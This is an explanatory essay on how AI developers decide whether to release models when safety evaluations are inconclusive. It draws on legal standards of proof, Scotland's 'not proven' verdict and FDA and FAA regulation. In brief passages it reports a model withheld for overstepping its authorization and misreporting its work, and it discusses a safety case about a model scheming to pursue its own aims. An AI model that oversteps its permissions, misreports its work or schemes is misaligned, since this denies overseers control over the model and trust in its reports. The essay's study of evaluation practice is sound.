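# Standards of proof and inconclusive results in decisions to release AI models

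## The release decision and the questions inside it

After training a model, an AI developer has to decide whether to release it to everyone, restrict it to some users, or hold it back. Before deciding, the developer tests how capable the model is, whether it stays within the permissions that users give it, and whether it could help someone do serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Often the tests do not settle whether the model is safe enough, and the developer has to choose anyway. Courts, drug regulators and aircraft certifiers have dealt with incomplete proof for much longer and have written rules for it. AI companies only began to publish theirs in September 2023.

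Companies made all three choices within about two weeks in the autumn of 2026. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. In CNN's *‘Didn’t quite meet the bar’* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less lazy but fell short on staying within its authorization and on how it reported its work to users. Two days later Google kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A small group of testers got it first, mainly for cyber defence, and wider access was to follow once Google was satisfied that the model was robust, as Schenck reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). On 13 October Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu announced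 in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google therefore made two decisions about the same model within a fortnight, presumably with more information the second time.

### Evaluations, safety cases and safety policies

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that would cause severe harm. Testers compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a policy or law requires stronger safeguards. They can rarely measure the ability directly. Letting an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a chatbot's help would be too dangerous, for example, so testers use stand-ins. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a multiple-choice exam on how to synthesise a pathogen. Another stand-in is the uplift trial, which measures how far people get with a difficult task when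 a model helps them. In both cases, someone still has to argue from the test result to the dangerous ability itself.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear and aviation industries use them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explores how they might work for the most capable AI models. A case has an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event, and the evidence is test results and reports from outside experts. The scope is a model that anyone with a free account can use, up to a set amount of later improvement, after which the developer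 has to write a new case. A reviewer inside or outside the company checks the case before it goes to the decision-maker, such as the board or a regulator. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise.

Practice lags behind this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes safety case methods as nascent and leaves open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast. Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it purely as research.

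A frontier safety policy, which some developers call a safety framework, covers a whole company, whereas a safety case covers one system. The developer uses the policy to set out in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, what the thresholds are, and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By the end of 2025, it had counted twelve companies with a published policy (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. These policies began as voluntary documents, but some now also have a legal purpose. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's new law and the European Union's code of practice.

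### Twenty failed attempts

Suppose testers ask a model 20 times to carry out a harmful task, such as writing a working attack on a piece of software, and it fails every time. The tests have shown neither that the model is dangerous nor that it is safe. A model with a true success rate of one in a hundred would fail 20 independent attempts in a row about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). An attacker who made 500 attempts with the same model would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

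Statisticians put this as "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", after the title of a 1995 paper by Douglas Altman and Martin Bland. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, estimates that around half of papers misreport a statistically non-significant result as "no effect". Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, re-examined 15 findings of "no effect" in cancer biology that a large project had tried to replicate. The project had counted 11 of them as successes because neither the original study nor the repeat found anything significant. Pawel and colleagues instead tested whether both studies had shown any effect to be smaller than a stated, generous margin. Only 4 of the 15 met that test, and the rest were inconclusive. They also note that a researcher can nearly always "replicate" a null result by running a study too small to find anything.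 A developer can likewise run a safety test too small to find a problem, on purpose or not.

Clean results count as evidence to the extent that a dangerous model would have been unlikely to produce them, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much. Suppose a test has 520 prompts, a dangerous model would respond harmfully to one prompt in 100, and an acceptable model would do so half as often. A clean result then shifts the odds about fourteenfold towards the acceptable model. If both rates were ten times lower, it would shift the odds by a factor of only about 1.3.

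This arithmetic holds only if the testers tried as hard as an attacker would. If they used clumsy prompts, a longer run of failures shows only that clumsy prompts fail. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives an example of testers drawing out too little of a model's ability, in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited just 5% of one class of software flaw on a cybersecurity benchmark. The paper concludes that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that policymakers treat the results as lower bounds and keep a safety margin. That seems sensible, though it leaves open how wide the margin should be.

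Conversely, a high score on a pathogen exam does not prove that a novice with the model could make a weapon, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations under- or overestimate the risk. The verdict, meaning the judgement of what the evidence shows, is therefore a pass if the evidence establishes that the model is safe enough, a fail if it establishes that the model is not, and inconclusive if it establishes neither.

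### Four questions

What counts as "establishing" something depends on rules that someone has to set, and arguments about AI releases tend to conflate four of them.

The burden of proof is the duty to prove a disputed point, and whoever bears it loses if the point stays unproved. The definition in Black's Law Dictionary, which New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* reproduces, covers the case where "the answer is simply too difficult to find", as it is in many AI evaluations. (The burden of production is a narrower duty to put forward enough evidence for a court to consider the claim at all.) *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and Krueger, 2024) proposes that developers bear the burden, by presenting evidence that they keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. *Taking control* (2023) objects that policies built around dangerous-capability tests reverse the burden, because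 development continues until somebody finds a danger. It also admits that AI experts do not know how to show safety affirmatively. If that is still so, a developer who bears the burden cannot meet it, and the rule works as a ban until the science improves. Some supporters would be content with a ban, but it is a much larger demand than the rule first appears to make.

The claim that a model is "safe" is too vague to test. The reviewers of the Gemini case found that its main claim concerned "severe harm" but that the document never defined the term, so they had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A developer might try to prove that its model failed a fixed list of tests, that the model lacks some ability, or that the risk from releasing it is low. The public cares about the risk, and a claim about risk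 is the hardest of the three to prove.

The standard of proof is how strong the proof of a claim must be, and people easily confuse it with the claim itself. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the one-in-ten-million figure belongs to the claim, since it states how much risk is acceptable. The standard of proof is how sure the board has to be that the true risk lies below that figure. Two boards using the same figure might set different standards, with one accepting "probably" and the other requiring near certainty. The reviewers of the Gemini case argue that the rigour should rise with the severity of the possible harm, and they found no analysis from Google DeepMind of how much rigour its case required.

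Finally, there has to be a default, meaning an outcome that applies if the proof falls short. In an ordinary lawsuit, a claimant who fails to prove their case gets nothing. For an AI model, failing to prove safety could mean holding the model back, releasing it to a few vetted users, or releasing it with extra filters. Placing the burden of proof on the developer does not settle which of these applies.

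In the table below, the same 20 failed attempts lead to different actions depending on how these questions are answered. The standard of proof is the largest acceptable chance that a model would fail all 20 attempts by luck even though the claim about it is false. That chance is about 12% for a model that succeeds on average once in 10 tries, and 82%, as calculated above, for one that succeeds once in 100.

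| Who must prove | Claim | Standard | Do 20 failures establish it? | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critics | The model can do the task | Any | No | Release |
| Developer | It succeeds less than once in 10 tries | 20% | Yes | Release |
| Developer | It succeeds less than once in 10 tries | 5% | No | Hold back |
| Developer | It succeeds less than once in 10 tries | 5% | No | Release to vetted users |
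| Developer | It succeeds less than once in 100 tries | 20% | No | Hold back |

Two people can agree completely on what the model did in testing and what it is likely to do next, but still disagree about releasing it.

### From verdict to action

A verdict on a model's safety can stay inconclusive for years, but the developer still has to decide who can use the model in the meantime, because on any given day a person either has access or doesn't. Restricting access still involves this choice, since it releases the model to some people and withholds it from everyone else. It also changes what the developer has to show. Showing that a model is safe enough with a few dozen security teams takes less evidence than showing that it is safe enough with millions of strangers.

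Asking for more tests doesn't avoid the decision, because the model has to be available or unavailable while the tests run. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee on OpenAI's board, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had many other times asked for more information or data before its final review, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). If a model is not yet out, such a request delays its release for as long as the committee holds off its review to wait for the answer, but a model already on sale would stay on sale.

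A default always turns an inconclusive verdict into an action, even if nobody has written the default down. Sometimes the wording of a rule sets it. Amazon's policy, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, provides for safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Under that wording alone, an inconclusive result has the same effect as a pass. If the wording were "unless evaluations demonstrate that it has not", the same result would trigger the safeguards. Where nobody has written a default, it is probably whatever was going to happen anyway, which for a commercial model with a launch date means release. A default of release leads to more false clearances, where an unsafe model is released, and a default of holding leads to more false holds, where a safe model is held back.

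Developers sometimes act more cautiously than their verdict or their policy requires. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a long report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company found it "hard to be confident" whether the model had passed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. It decided to apply strong real-time filters anyway. It also limited the model to a small number of partners because of its hacking ability, and noted that its safety policy had not required this limit.

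An outsider therefore cannot tell from the decision alone what the tests showed. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for not quite meeting the bar on staying within its authorization. That phrase could describe a model that testers had caught overstepping its permissions, or one that they had failed to show would respect them. The first model needs retraining, while the second may only need more tests.

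## How courts set the amount of proof and resolve doubt

Judges and juries also have to decide cases when the evidence leaves them unsure. In common-law countries (England, the United States and others whose legal systems descend from England's), the standard of proof they apply depends on the type of case, and the burden of proof usually falls on whoever brought the case.

### Three standards

A claimant in an ordinary civil lawsuit has to show that their claim is more likely true than false. This standard is called the balance of probabilities, or a preponderance of the evidence in the United States. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. That standard is much higher because a mistaken conviction can take away an innocent person's liberty. American courts also have an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence. Its uses include fraud claims in many states, medical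 decisions for patients who cannot make their own, and the termination of parental rights, according to *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016).

In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), which McCauliff (1982) discusses in *Burdens of Proof*, the US Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence to end a parent's rights. New York had required only a preponderance of the evidence. The Court thought wrongly ending parents' rights was worse than wrongly refusing to, because the parents would lose their child permanently, whereas a child left in foster care or an institution might still be adopted later. The dissenting judges agreed that the standard should reflect how harmful each mistake would be, but they gave more weight to the child's interests.

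British courts do not use the intermediate standard. Lord Carswell said in 2008 that the common law recognises only two standards, according to the blog post *Lioness or Alsatian?* (2008). Its title comes from a remark by another judge, Lord Hoffmann, that it takes stronger evidence to show that an animal in a London park was probably a lioness than that it was probably an Alsatian. The standard is the same for both animals, but lionesses are rarer in London. Likewise, a board might apply the same standard to every AI model but need much more evidence to believe that a small, old model can design a pathogen than to believe it of a new and powerful one.

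Judges are also not supposed to raise the standard of proof because a particular case is serious. Baroness Hale said so in a 2008 case about taking children into care, which Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) summarises. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wanted proof to be more rigorous when the possible harm is more severe. Courts adjust for severity only coarsely, by assigning a standard to each whole category of case.

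### What the words mean to judges and jurors

Courts nearly always state the standards in words. Researchers have asked judges and jurors to express them as probabilities, and the table shows the average answers.

| Study | Who answered | Balance of probabilities | Clear and convincing | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simon and Mahan | Judges | 61% | – | 89% |
| Simon and Mahan | 69 jurors | 77% | – | 79% |
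| Simon and Mahan | 88 students | 76% | – | 89% |
| McCauliff | 170 to 175 federal judges | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| *Legal Standards By The Numbers* | 124 judges | 54% | 73% | 90% |

On average, judges have given much the same answers for forty years. The most recent survey, which ran from 2007 to 2012, used a convenience sample of judges at training conferences. The standard deviation of their answers was about 5 percentage points for the balance of probabilities, 11 for clear and convincing evidence and 7 for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Individual judges can still differ a lot. In 1978 a federal judge in New York polled the ten judges of his district, and McCauliff reprints their answers. Nine put proof beyond reasonable doubt at between 76% and 95%, and the tenth said he could not estimate it numerically.

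Jurors differ far more. For *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, Simon and Mahan (1971) had people on jury duty in Illinois listen to a recorded murder trial, then asked how likely guilt would have to be before they convicted. Of the 69 jurors, 25 required complete certainty, while 11 would have convicted at a probability of 50% or lower. The jurors also set the civil standard almost as high as the criminal one. If they did so in real lawsuits, claimants whose case was 65% likely to be true would lose, although they are legally entitled to win.

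Recent research in England found a similar problem. English judges tell jurors to convict only if they are "sure". *Comprehension of "sure" as the description of the criminal standard of proof* (McKeown, Keane and Stares, 2025) reports a survey of 1,152 people eligible for jury service in England and Wales. According to New Law Journal's *How sure is ‘sure’ enough?* (2026), 76% of respondents thought they had to be "absolutely certain", 10% thought "probable" was enough, and only 5% correctly identified both the probability required and the kind of doubt that should lead to an acquittal.

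These surveys record what people say their threshold is, and people may vote differently in a real case. Experiments with mock juries suggest that the wording of a standard does affect verdicts. According to *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a review of this research, stricter standards led to fewer verdicts against the defendant when researchers expressed them as percentages (51%, 71% or 91%), but not when they used the usual legal phrases.

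Even so, more than 90% of the judges in Simon's survey opposed having jurors decide by estimating probabilities. In 2004 an appeal court in Washington, D.C., overturned a finding of robbery against a juvenile because the only witness had put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The majority cited Simon and Mahan's figures to show that this was too low. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". His objection has some merit, because a witness who says "seven or eight" may not mean a probability. Still, an AI company that promises to "rule out" a dangerous ability without saying how certain it must be is using the kind of phrase that jurors interpret in very different ways. Its experts might agree on what the phrase means as closely as judges do, but someone would need to ask them to find out.

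### How a court resolves doubt

A judge may hear all the evidence and still be unable to tell whether something happened. Lord Hoffmann said in *In re B (Children)*, the same 2008 care case, that the law is a binary system "in which the only values are 0 and 1", so a court cannot find that something might have happened. If the party with the burden of proof fails to discharge it, the court treats the fact as not having happened.

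A criminal acquittal therefore does not mean the jury thought the accused was innocent. A juror who understands reasonable doubt as most judges do should vote to acquit if they think guilt is 80% likely, just as they should if they are certain the accused was somewhere else at the time. The verdict is "not guilty" in both cases, and nobody outside the jury room can tell which view the jury held. In California, someone who wants an official statement that they did not commit the crime has to petition for a separate declaration of "factual innocence" (Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, *Beyond Doubt*, 2022).

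### Scotland's third verdict

For about three centuries, Scottish juries could choose between guilty, not guilty and "not proven". The third option arose by accident, as Chalmers and colleagues recount. In the 17th century, juries began to state only whether particular facts were proven, leaving the judge to decide on guilt. A trial in 1728 re-established their right to say "not guilty", but they kept the old phrase too. Not proven had the same legal effect as not guilty, so the accused went free. Between 2015 and 2020, it made up 30.5% of jury acquittals.

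Appeal judges discouraged trial judges from explaining the difference between "not guilty" and "not proven", and legal writers never agreed on it. *The Three-Verdict Problem* (Whiteley, 2024) contrasts two Victorian views. A. V. Dicey held that because juries had a third verdict available, "not guilty" had to mean that they believed the accused was innocent, and "not proven" covered everyone in between. William Forsyth held that "not guilty" meant only that the prosecution had failed to prove its case, as it does in England. On that view, "not proven" cast special suspicion on someone whom the law was supposed to presume innocent. Whiteley sides with Dicey, whose version closely matches the pass, fail and inconclusive verdicts on an AI model.

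The best evidence on how jurors used the "not proven" verdict comes from the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, published in 2019. Its researchers, who included Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, recruited 64 mock juries with 863 jurors in all. Each jury watched an hour-long film of a rape or assault trial and then deliberated for up to 90 minutes. Only half of the juries could return "not proven". The researchers also varied the size of the jury and the majority it needed.

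Of the 32 juries that had the third verdict, 26 acquitted, and 24 of those chose "not proven". The researchers had deliberately balanced the evidence to provoke discussion of that verdict, so the proportion would be lower in ordinary trials. Individual jurors were less likely to favour a conviction when "not proven" was available, so the third verdict took some support from "guilty" as well as from "not guilty". This result comes from jurors' own preferences, because 64 juries were too few to show a difference in verdicts. When the researchers analysed the two trials separately, the result was statistically significant only for the assault. If the same thing happens among people who judge AI evaluations, letting them answer "inconclusive" would reduce the number of fails as well as passes.

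Supporters of the verdict argued that it protected innocent people by giving a jury that suspected the accused but lacked proof an alternative to "guilty". They also said that it showed the complainer (the alleged victim) that the jury had not disbelieved her. Opponents replied that it stigmatised people who had not been proved guilty, denied complainers closure, and let jurors compromise when they should have decided. Chalmers and colleagues interviewed complainers whose cases had ended with this verdict and concluded that Scotland should abolish it. The mock trials suggest that juries would convict fewer people when they have three verdicts to choose from, but they cannot settle whether the verdict protects innocent people. A scripted trial has no true culprit, so nobody can say whether the extra convictions under two verdicts would have been wrongful. Lorimer reports in *Mock jury research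 should not be the basis for reform* that JUSTICE Scotland, a law reform group, thought the research an unsuitable basis for reform.

The Scottish Parliament abolished the not proven verdict in the *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025*, passed on 17 September 2025 and given Royal Assent on 30 October. The change took effect for new trials on 1 January 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*. On the same day, the majority needed to convict rose from 8 of the 15 jurors to 10. The higher majority matters because, in the mock trials, juries of 15 with two verdicts and a simple majority had produced the most support for conviction. Days before the new rules began, the Law Society of Scotland still expressed "significant concerns" in *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition*.

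Scotland's "not proven" verdict failed partly because it had the same legal effect as "not guilty". *Scottish jury research* cites a 1993 poll for the BBC in which 48% of the Scottish public wrongly believed that prosecutors could retry someone after a "not proven" verdict if new evidence appeared. For an AI model, reopening the decision in that situation would be sensible. An inconclusive verdict is worth having if it leads to a different outcome from a pass or a fail, such as another test or a narrower release. Otherwise it only describes the evidence more accurately.

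### The gatecrasher

The proof paradox is a problem for the view that a standard of proof is a probability. On that view, any evidence that makes the probability high enough is sufficient. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known counterexample in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Suppose 1,000 people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid, and the organisers issued no tickets. They sue one spectator for the price of admission, and nothing else is known about him. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1%, so on the balance of probabilities he should lose. By the same reasoning, the organisers could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. Few people think a court should allow this, but it is hard to explain why. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the puzzle, because the case seems much the same if only ten people paid.

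Cohen concluded that legal proof uses a different notion of probability from the one statisticians use. According to McCauliff's summary, nobody can express Cohen's notion in numbers. Other explanations keep ordinary probability and add a requirement.

One reason to rule against the organisers is that their evidence is suspiciously thin. They could have issued tickets or found a witness, and a court should not reward them for offering only a headcount. This is a good reason in many real cases, but the unease about relying on a headcount remains even if no better evidence could exist.

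Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the evidence has to be causally connected to what this particular defendant did. An eyewitness who says she saw him climb the fence probably says so because he climbed it. The headcount has no such connection to him. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher made a related point in 2012. If he had paid, the headcount would have been almost the same, but the eyewitness would probably have said something different. They thought this mattered to courts mainly because of incentives. If courts decided cases on headcounts, paying for admission would not protect a spectator from being sued, so he would have less reason to pay.

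Other explanations concern the state of mind a verdict requires. On the "full belief" theory, which Whiteley favours for criminal trials, jurors must believe that the accused did it, not just think it very likely. Many philosophers would say that someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery should not believe outright that it has lost until she sees the draw, even though she knows it will almost certainly lose. On the "relative plausibility" theory, jurors compare the two sides' accounts of what happened, and the organisers have no account of how this man got in.

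If 501 of 1,000 jars of baby food were contaminated and nobody could tell which, the owner should destroy them all, and should do the same if only five were contaminated. This does no injustice to the good jars, whereas a judgment against the spectator accuses him of something, and much of the resistance to statistical evidence seems to come from that accusation. Holding back an AI model doesn't accuse the model of anything, so a board that thinks the model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe can act on that number without first believing that the model is dangerous.

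The worries about thin evidence and incentives do apply to AI models, however. Suppose a developer wants to release a new model untested because none of its last 30 models caused a disaster. That record is some evidence that the new model is safe, although it is weaker than it looks if the new model is much more capable. But the record would be the same whether or not the new model was dangerous. A board that accepted it would also give the developer no reason to make the new model safe, or to find out whether it was. The board should ask for tests of the model itself for these practical reasons, which don't depend on fairness to the model.

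Fairness to the developer is less clear. If a regulator refused to license a company's model only because most of its competitors' models had proved unsafe, the company could reasonably feel as unfairly treated as the spectator who had paid. But the refusal would not be a finding of wrongdoing, and the company could often respond with better evidence, which the spectator cannot do.

### Past facts and a single decision

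Unlike trials, release decisions are mostly about what will happen, so Lord Hoffmann's binary rule works badly for them. In the care case, the Lords held that only a proven past event could establish that a child was likely to suffer harm in future. If a judge thought there was a 40% chance that a parent had abused a child, and nothing else had been proved, the judge had to treat the abuse as not having happened when assessing the risk. In family law, this prevents the state from removing children on suspicion. But a release board that treated a 40% chance that a model could help build a weapon as zero would be ignoring the most important information it had.

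Courts also aim to settle a dispute for good. McCauliff describes a finding that meets the standard as "true" for the purpose of entering judgment and ending the matter. A jury that cannot agree may lead to a second trial, and an appeal court may order a rehearing. But a judge normally has to work with the evidence the parties bring and cannot commission a new experiment when the old ones are unclear. Later tests also cannot recover some facts, such as a getaway car's number plate if nobody looked at it.

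An AI developer still has the model, so doubt is often a reason to keep testing it. The developer can run more attempts, hire better testers, or release the model to a few users and watch what they do with it. The court's question of who loses if no more evidence turns up becomes pressing only when further tests are too slow, too expensive or unlikely to help. It is most pressing when a developer is about to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because the developer can't withdraw the model after a bad test result once other people have copies.

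## How regulators of drugs, aircraft, reactors and chemicals treat missing proof

Like a release board, regulators who license drugs or aircraft must judge future harm and can ask for more tests. Most of these regimes put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. They differ more in what they accept as proof and in whether the manufacturer can sell the product while proof is missing.

### Medicines

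Until 1962, American law required a company to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973, copy at FindLaw), the FDA told Hynson that its studies of a drug called Lutrexin were too poorly controlled to justify the company's claims, but let the drug go on sale because the law covered only safety. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, the FDA has had to refuse a new drug, and withdraw an approved one, if "substantial evidence" of effectiveness is lacking. An expert panel found Hynson's evidence insufficient, and the FDA moved to withdraw Lutrexin. The FDA didn't have to show that Lutrexin was useless, because under the new law doubt about whether it worked was a reason to remove it.

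The current statute, in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, requires the FDA to refuse a drug if the tests show that it is unsafe, if they do not show that it is safe, or if the agency has too little information to tell. The FDA's rule, in eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA* (new drug application), lists the same three grounds. Failed and inconclusive tests therefore have the same immediate result, which is refusal. Every drug has side effects, so "safe" here means that the benefits outweigh the risks for the use on the label.

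"Substantial evidence" refers to a kind of evidence, not a probability. It means "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what the label claims. The same section of the statute also requires courts to accept the FDA's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supports them. There the phrase has its ordinary and much weaker legal meaning of enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion.

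The FDA's rules, in the eCFR, set out what makes a study well controlled. The company has to compare the drug with something else, such as a placebo, and take steps against bias, such as assigning patients at random. Isolated case reports don't count. If a company wants to show that its drug is as good as an existing one, its report should also assess whether the trial could have detected a difference, because two drugs can perform alike when neither works. An AI developer that reports finding no dangerous ability in a model could reasonably be asked to show that its test could have found one.

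For decades the FDA normally expected two such trials, partly because the statute speaks of "investigations" in the plural. The second trial guards against chance results. A company that tests an inert substance has a 250 in 10,000 chance of a falsely favourable result from one trial, and a 6 in 10,000 chance of falsely favourable results from two. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) gives these figures. It announced in February that the FDA would normally ask for only one trial, plus confirmatory evidence. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. The agency issued draft guidance in June, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2026). Confirmatory evidence might be trials of the same drug in a related disease, or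 trials of similar drugs.

The change is smaller than it sounds. Congress has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, and *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the most common number of studies behind a new drug fell to one in 2017. The statute hasn't changed, and the company still has to prove that its drug works. But the narrower burden of justifying the number of trials may shift. The law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the FDA might now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas previously a company had to justify stopping at one.

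Critics object both to the policy and to how it came about. Patricia Zettler, a specialist in FDA law, said in STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* that the agency had already drawn criticism for too often approving drugs on the basis of one trial. Other lawyers doubted that it could ignore the two-trial standard altogether. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

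The second trial gives more protection when fewer of the drugs that companies test work. Suppose one in ten works, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. About 20% of the drugs that succeed in one trial at the usual threshold would be useless, compared with under 1% of those that succeed in two. If half of the drugs work, the useless share after a single trial is only about 3%. Prasad and Makary's argument relies on modern drugs being closer to the second case, since biologists now understand better why a drug ought to work. The draft guidance accepts the corollary that a single trial at the usual threshold may not be enough when a drug starts out unlikely to work. It also warns that two identical trials can share the same flaw, so two different ones may be more convincing.

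The FDA also relaxes its demands when delay would be harmful. For life-threatening diseases with no good treatment, the draft guidance allows "somewhat greater uncertainty about effectiveness", and sometimes a looser threshold for statistical significance. Courts are not supposed to adjust the standard of proof to the individual case. The FDA says it is applying one standard flexibly, but for a company with a marginal result, the effect is probably much the same as lowering the standard.

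### Refusal that stays open

When the FDA decides not to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Complete response letter to the applicant* (2012), which was still in force in 2026, the letter means the agency will not approve the application "in its present form". It lists the deficiencies and, where possible, recommends ways to address them. The company can fix the problems and resubmit, which starts a new review of two or six months. It can instead ask for a hearing, or withdraw the application without harming its chances later. If it does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn.

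A company can go through this loop several times. A cancer treatment from Hengrui Pharma and Elevar Therapeutics received its third rejection in July 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*. When the letters are published, outsiders can also learn whether the FDA thought a drug was bad or merely unproven. The FDA said it would publish new letters promptly, but Fierce Biotech reports that the agency paused publication in April 2026, after an unnamed drug company petitioned against it, and posted another batch in July.

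The default is different when a company first wants to test a drug on people. Under the statute, a trial may begin 30 days after the company submits its information, including its laboratory and animal data, unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold". So if the agency doesn't act, the company can start a small supervised trial but can't start selling the drug. Its investigators must normally get each participant's informed consent.

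### Conditional approval and the case of Makena

Because some patients can't wait for complete evidence, the FDA can grant a drug for a serious condition "accelerated approval" before its benefit is proven. The drug must affect something "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, such as tumour size. Where doubt remains about the benefit, the company must then run a further trial to confirm it.

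The FDA used this route in February 2011 for Makena, an injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The first trial had 463 women, according to RAPS's *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*. Fewer of the women who took the drug gave birth before 37 weeks. The trial did not show that their babies were healthier, and was not designed to. The FDA judged that fewer early births would probably mean healthier babies, and required a second trial to check.

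That trial enrolled nearly four times as many women. Its results came in 2019 and showed no benefit for mothers or babies (Axios, *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment*, 2023). It also didn't reproduce the reduction in early births. FDA staff proposed withdrawing the drug in October 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place two years later.

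*Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) sets out the arguments over Makena. The manufacturer, Covis, agreed that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit. It argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States, and was therefore too small to detect an effect. It also presented new analyses in which the drug seemed to help women with a worse history. FDA staff replied that those analyses were done after the fact, and that a similar analysis of the first trial did not show the same pattern. An advisory committee voted 15 to 0 that the second trial had not verified the benefit, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence as a whole did not show that Makena worked. The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023.

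Formally, the company always had the burden of proof. The rules allow the FDA to withdraw a drug when the confirmatory trial "fails to verify clinical benefit", and the agency doesn't have to prove that the drug is useless. But from 2011, any delay in settling the question kept Makena on the market instead of off it. The drug was on sale for twelve years, more than three of them after the negative trial. RAPS reports that companies often finish confirmatory trials late, and that the FDA has mostly relied on companies to withdraw failed drugs voluntarily. Congress revised the withdrawal procedure in December 2022, though not for cases already under way. An AI model released provisionally, with a promise of further testing, could likewise stay available after disappointing tests unless its developer decides beforehand what happens in that case.

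### Aircraft and one in a billion

An aircraft manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new airliner complies with the agency's design rules. One of them, section 25.1309, requires any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". In its guidance, the FAA interprets this as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour.

The number comes from a rough calculation. When regulators devised it, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one per ten million flight hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one per billion flight hours.

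Test flights cannot practically confirm that a failure occurs less than once in a billion flight hours. Testers would need about three billion hours without that failure to be 95% confident. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

Designers therefore estimate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose either of two computers can control a system, and tests show that each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. That figure is so low mostly because of the independence, which the tests did not measure. A failure in a shared power supply, or a mechanic making the same mistake on both computers, could disable them at once.

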